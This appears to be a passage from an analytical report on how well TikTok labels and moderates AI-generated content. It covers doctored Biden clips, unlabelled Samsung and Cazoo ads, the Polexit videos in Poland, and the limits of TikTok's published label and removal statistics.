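A week before TikTok promised to read Content Credentials, Winstanley and Carter (2024) of Media Matters, a left-leaning American media watchdog, published *TikTok is allowing users to spread manipulated videos of Biden*, which covered two doctored clips of the US president. In one, Biden visits a convenience store near Pittsburgh to jeers and swearing that reportedly came from a recording of a protester heckling his motorcade in Maui the year before. The other shows him visiting a business in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where people did heckle him, but someone had reportedly added more profanity. Winstanley and Carter found at least three TikTok posts of the first clip and seven of the second, none of which disclosed the change.

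The Pittsburgh clip apparently combined real footage with a real recording, which requires no generative AI. TikTok would have had no AI metadata to read, and an "AI-generated" label would have been wrong. But at the time TikTok also asked users to disclose "manipulated media that shows realistic scenes" with a sticker or caption such as "altered", so the people who posted the clips seem to have broken that rule. Even a disclosure might not have been enough, because the same policy banned combining video and audio in a way that could mislead people about real events. The case is better evidence about TikTok's moderation of misleading edits than about its AI labels. Winstanley and Carter do not report a reply from TikTok.

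The following year, *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* (Richards, 2025) described videos apparently made with Google's Veo generator. Among them, Media Matters found videos of cars running over protesters and re-enactments of Ku Klux Klan attacks. A label would have solved little either, since TikTok prohibits videos that dehumanise racial and ethnic groups, however they were made.

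### Ads from Samsung and Cazoo

TikTok has fewer excuses for a missing label on an ad than on an ordinary post, because it knows who the advertiser is, takes money to show the ad, and checks it first. TikTok states in its *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, that it reviews all ads before they run, usually within 24 hours. It reviews some again later, for instance if users report them or they reach a certain number of views. TikTok can therefore ask an advertiser about AI use and refuse the ad if the answer is unsatisfactory.

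The disclosure rule for ads is also broader, according to the policy quoted in The Verge's March 2026 article *Why can't TikTok identify AI generated ads when I can?* Creators only have to label realistic content, while advertisers have to disclose anything that AI has generated or "significantly" modified. TikTok's examples include images, video or audio that are "completely AI-generated". On that wording, a wholly AI-generated cartoon needs a disclosure if it is an ad but not if it is an ordinary post. (The marketing agency Stellar Search tells advertisers that only realistic content needs a disclosure in ads too, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's wording.) Advertisers can use TikTok's label or add their own disclaimer, caption, watermark or sticker. According to Billo's advertiser guide, *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, TikTok rejects or restricts an ad if it finds undisclosed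 AI content.

For several weeks, The Verge's reporter saw TikTok ads that looked AI-generated but saw no AI disclosure on any of them. Some promoted the privacy display on Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra phone. YouTube videos that appeared to come from the same campaign had a note in their descriptions saying that AI tools had helped make them, but the TikTok ads did not. Among Samsung's ordinary TikTok posts, some had TikTok's AI label, some mentioned AI in the video's small print, and several had neither, even though Samsung had disclosed AI use for the same videos on YouTube.

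The YouTube disclosures make this case stronger than most, because nobody has to judge by eye whether the videos are AI-generated. They also make it hard to believe that Samsung didn't know. Samsung did not respond to The Verge. TikTok pointed to its advertising rules and its C2PA partnership, but declined to explain on the record why the ads had no label. Samsung may have failed to declare the AI use, or TikTok may have failed to show the declaration to viewers, but the ads got through TikTok's review either way.

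TikTok ads for Cazoo, a British used-car retailer, contained errors typical of AI video, such as a dentist's drill that changed shape and jumped between hands. The ads had no AI disclosure when the reporter first saw them. After flagging ads to the companies involved, the reporter found the words "advertiser labeled as AI-generated" at the bottom. The wording suggests that Cazoo, not TikTok's detection system, added the label. A promotional video on Cazoo's own account, which was not running as an ad, still had no label.

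Two advertisers in one reporter's feed can't show what share of AI ads go unlabelled. TikTok's EU filing doesn't help much either. It counts 2,044 ads removed for misinformation in the EU in the second half of 2025, but an ad for a phone can lack an AI disclosure without being misinformation. The legal risk for advertisers has grown. The EU, India, China and New York now require AI labels on certain ads, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

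### Videos urging Poland to leave the EU

In December 2025, a TikTok profile attracted attention in Poland with apparently AI-generated videos of young women in national colours calling for "Polexit", Poland's departure from the EU. Polish authorities suspected a Russian disinformation campaign, partly because some of the texts contained Russian syntax, according to Heise's *AI disinformation on TikTok*.

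On 29 December, Poland's deputy digitalisation minister wrote to the European Commission. Standerski (2025), in *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform*, asked it to:

- open an investigation under the Digital Services Act;
- require TikTok to report on the scale and reach of the videos and on its response;
- consider interim measures to limit their spread;
- coordinate with the Polish regulator.

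In his letter, Standerski accused TikTok of failing to ensure "effective transparency measures regarding the origin of such materials". He did not say outright that the videos lacked an AI label, so the letter is weak evidence of a labelling failure. Brussels Signal's *Polish government calls on Brussels to stop TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (2026) noted that he gave no evidence of how the videos threatened public order.

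Heise reported that TikTok told the media it had already removed some of the content for breaking its guidelines. The profile also disappeared, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Poland urges EU to probe TikTok over AI-generated disinformation*. It is unclear which guideline TikTok applied. Its AI policy bans fake footage of public figures taking political positions and fake material from news organisations, but a video of an invented woman giving her opinion about the EU is neither. Such a video would seem to be allowed if it were labelled, unless TikTok could show another violation, such as a network of accounts working together to deceive people. The AI label therefore matters more for this kind of video than for a fake video of Biden, which TikTok can remove whether or not it is labelled.

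The Commission responded on 2 January 2026. Its spokesperson, Eva Hrncirova, said it would contact the Polish authorities to examine whether the content was compatible with the DSA. Several outlets presented this as a probe, including Kohanets, in *Brussels Probes TikTok After Poland Flags AI-Generated Videos*, but the steps they described were preliminary. The Commission was gathering details and assessing whether TikTok had met its obligations, which fell short of the formal proceedings Standerski wanted. It already had formal proceedings open against TikTok, begun in December 2024, over suspected manipulation during Romania's presidential election.

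TikTok confirmed some removals in the Polish case. AI Forensics had less evidence about @realscarytok, an account that became inaccessible in October 2025 after receiving more than 85 million views. The group infers that TikTok removed the account but could not confirm this. If TikTok did remove it, the reason may have been unrelated to labels.

### What the label totals leave out

TikTok's main evidence in its defence is the number of videos with a label. That number more than doubled in under eight months, from 1.3 billion in November 2025 to more than 3 billion by July 2026. The second figure appears in ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026), which closely follows a company announcement. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) dates that announcement to 10 July.

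That could mean that a larger share of AI videos now get a label, or that people post more AI videos. A rough calculation illustrates why the total of 3 billion labelled videos can't show what share of AI videos have a label. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, or about 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to Music In Africa's *TikTok removed more than 820 000 videos in Kenya*, which implies around 35 billion uploads a quarter. At that pace, people uploaded nearly 90 billion videos between the two announcements, and the 1.7 billion new labels would cover about 2% of them. The true figure could differ, since some labels may have gone on older videos and the number of uploads may have grown. At 2%, about half of AI videos would have a label if 4% of uploads were AI-generated, but only about a tenth would if 20% were.

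TikTok's figures for Europe are more detailed. *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) gives those for the first half of 2025, and the March 2026 filing gives those for the second half.

| EU and other EEA countries | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator-labelled videos | More than 8.7 million | Not given separately |
| Automatically labelled videos | About 5.5 million | Not given separately |
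| Videos with the tag "AI-generated" | Not given | 22.5 million |
| Videos removed under the policy on AI and edited media | Fewer than 25,000 | 172,621 |

By its own count, TikTok applied about 39% of the labels in the first half of the year. AI Forensics and Kuipers found that creators had added about 96% of the official labels in their larger 2025 samples, which would leave 4% for TikTok. Both figures can be correct. TikTok automatically labels videos made with its own AI effects, and Greer attributes more consistent labelling partly to changes in TikTok's own features and camera. The researchers' samples probably consisted mostly of videos made with other companies' tools, which are much harder for TikTok to recognise. If so, the 5.5 million automatic labels are poor evidence that TikTok catches the content its critics worry about.

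It isn't clear how much labelling grew in the second half of the year. Elsewhere in the filing, TikTok uses "AI-generated" for the label it applies itself and "Creator labelled as AI-generated" for the one creators apply. If the 22.5 million videos are only those TikTok labelled itself, automatic labelling roughly quadrupled in six months. If they also include videos labelled by creators, the total rose by a little under 60%.

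The removal figures are also hard to interpret. Greer presented a 53% fall in removals in the first half of 2025 as good news, under the heading "clearer labels, fewer takedowns". Removals then rose about sevenfold. A fall can mean that people posted fewer harmful videos or that TikTok found fewer of them, and a rise is just as ambiguous. The second-half figures do show that TikTok often removed videos late. Users in the EU had viewed the removed AI and edited videos 513 million times, compared with 459 million views for videos removed as misinformation. Worldwide, AI-generated and edited media made up 1.8% of the videos TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025, according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*, which would be about 3.2 million videos. None of these figures shows how many videos TikTok removed for lacking a label.

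### New measures since November 2025

TikTok announced several changes on 19 November 2025, four weeks after Indicator published its first audit and two weeks before AI Forensics' December report. It did not present them as a response to criticism. The changes included invisible watermarks and a control that lets people see more or less AI-generated content in their feeds, though not remove it entirely. In March, TikTok (2026) said the control was still being tested, and it said the same in July. The control also depends on TikTok identifying which videos are AI-generated, so it may well miss those that go unlabelled.

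The July announcement came closer to addressing AI Forensics' criticism. TikTok said it would test better detection of accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam about politics and current events, financial advice, and medicine. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* reported that the tests would begin within weeks. These priorities are sensible and might have covered the Polexit profile, but they would not cover many of the agentic AI accounts in AI Forensics' sample, which posted sexualised videos of women. TikTok set no public target for the tests, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether they worked.

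Education was another large part of the July package. TikTok had raised its spending on expert-made videos about AI from $2 million to more than $4 million, and said the programme had generated over 200 million views. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) took the emphasis on education as a sign that labels were not doing enough. It cited 2025 research in which labels that only told people content was AI-generated had little effect on whether they said they would engage with it. Unlike the criticism of enforcement, this one would apply even if TikTok labelled every AI video.

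In the July announcement, TikTok also said it was joining C2PA's steering committee. In a press release on 27 July, C2PA's chair, Clement Wolf, praised the company's "early and scaled implementation" of Content Credentials (C2PA, 2026). The seat gives TikTok a say in the technical specification, which could help if incompatible versions are one reason labels go missing. It does not show that TikTok reads the credentials reliably, and eight weeks later the platform missed both OpenAI files in the September upload test. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, had told Indicator after its first audit that researchers and regulators "can't just assume that because something has been launched, it is working".

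TikTok launched two more tools in November 2026. Hutchinson reported that one lets anyone, even without an account, upload an image or video and check whether it came from TikTok's own AI features. It cannot identify videos made with other companies' generators, which account for most of the labelling failures. The other lets politicians and accounts with many followers search for their likeness and report AI-generated content that shows them without their consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reported that TikTok released it worldwide ahead of a series of European elections in 2027. The tool should help politicians who appear in deepfakes, if their staff check for matches and report them. It would not have helped with the Polexit videos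 if the women in them were invented, because there would have been no real person to report the misuse.
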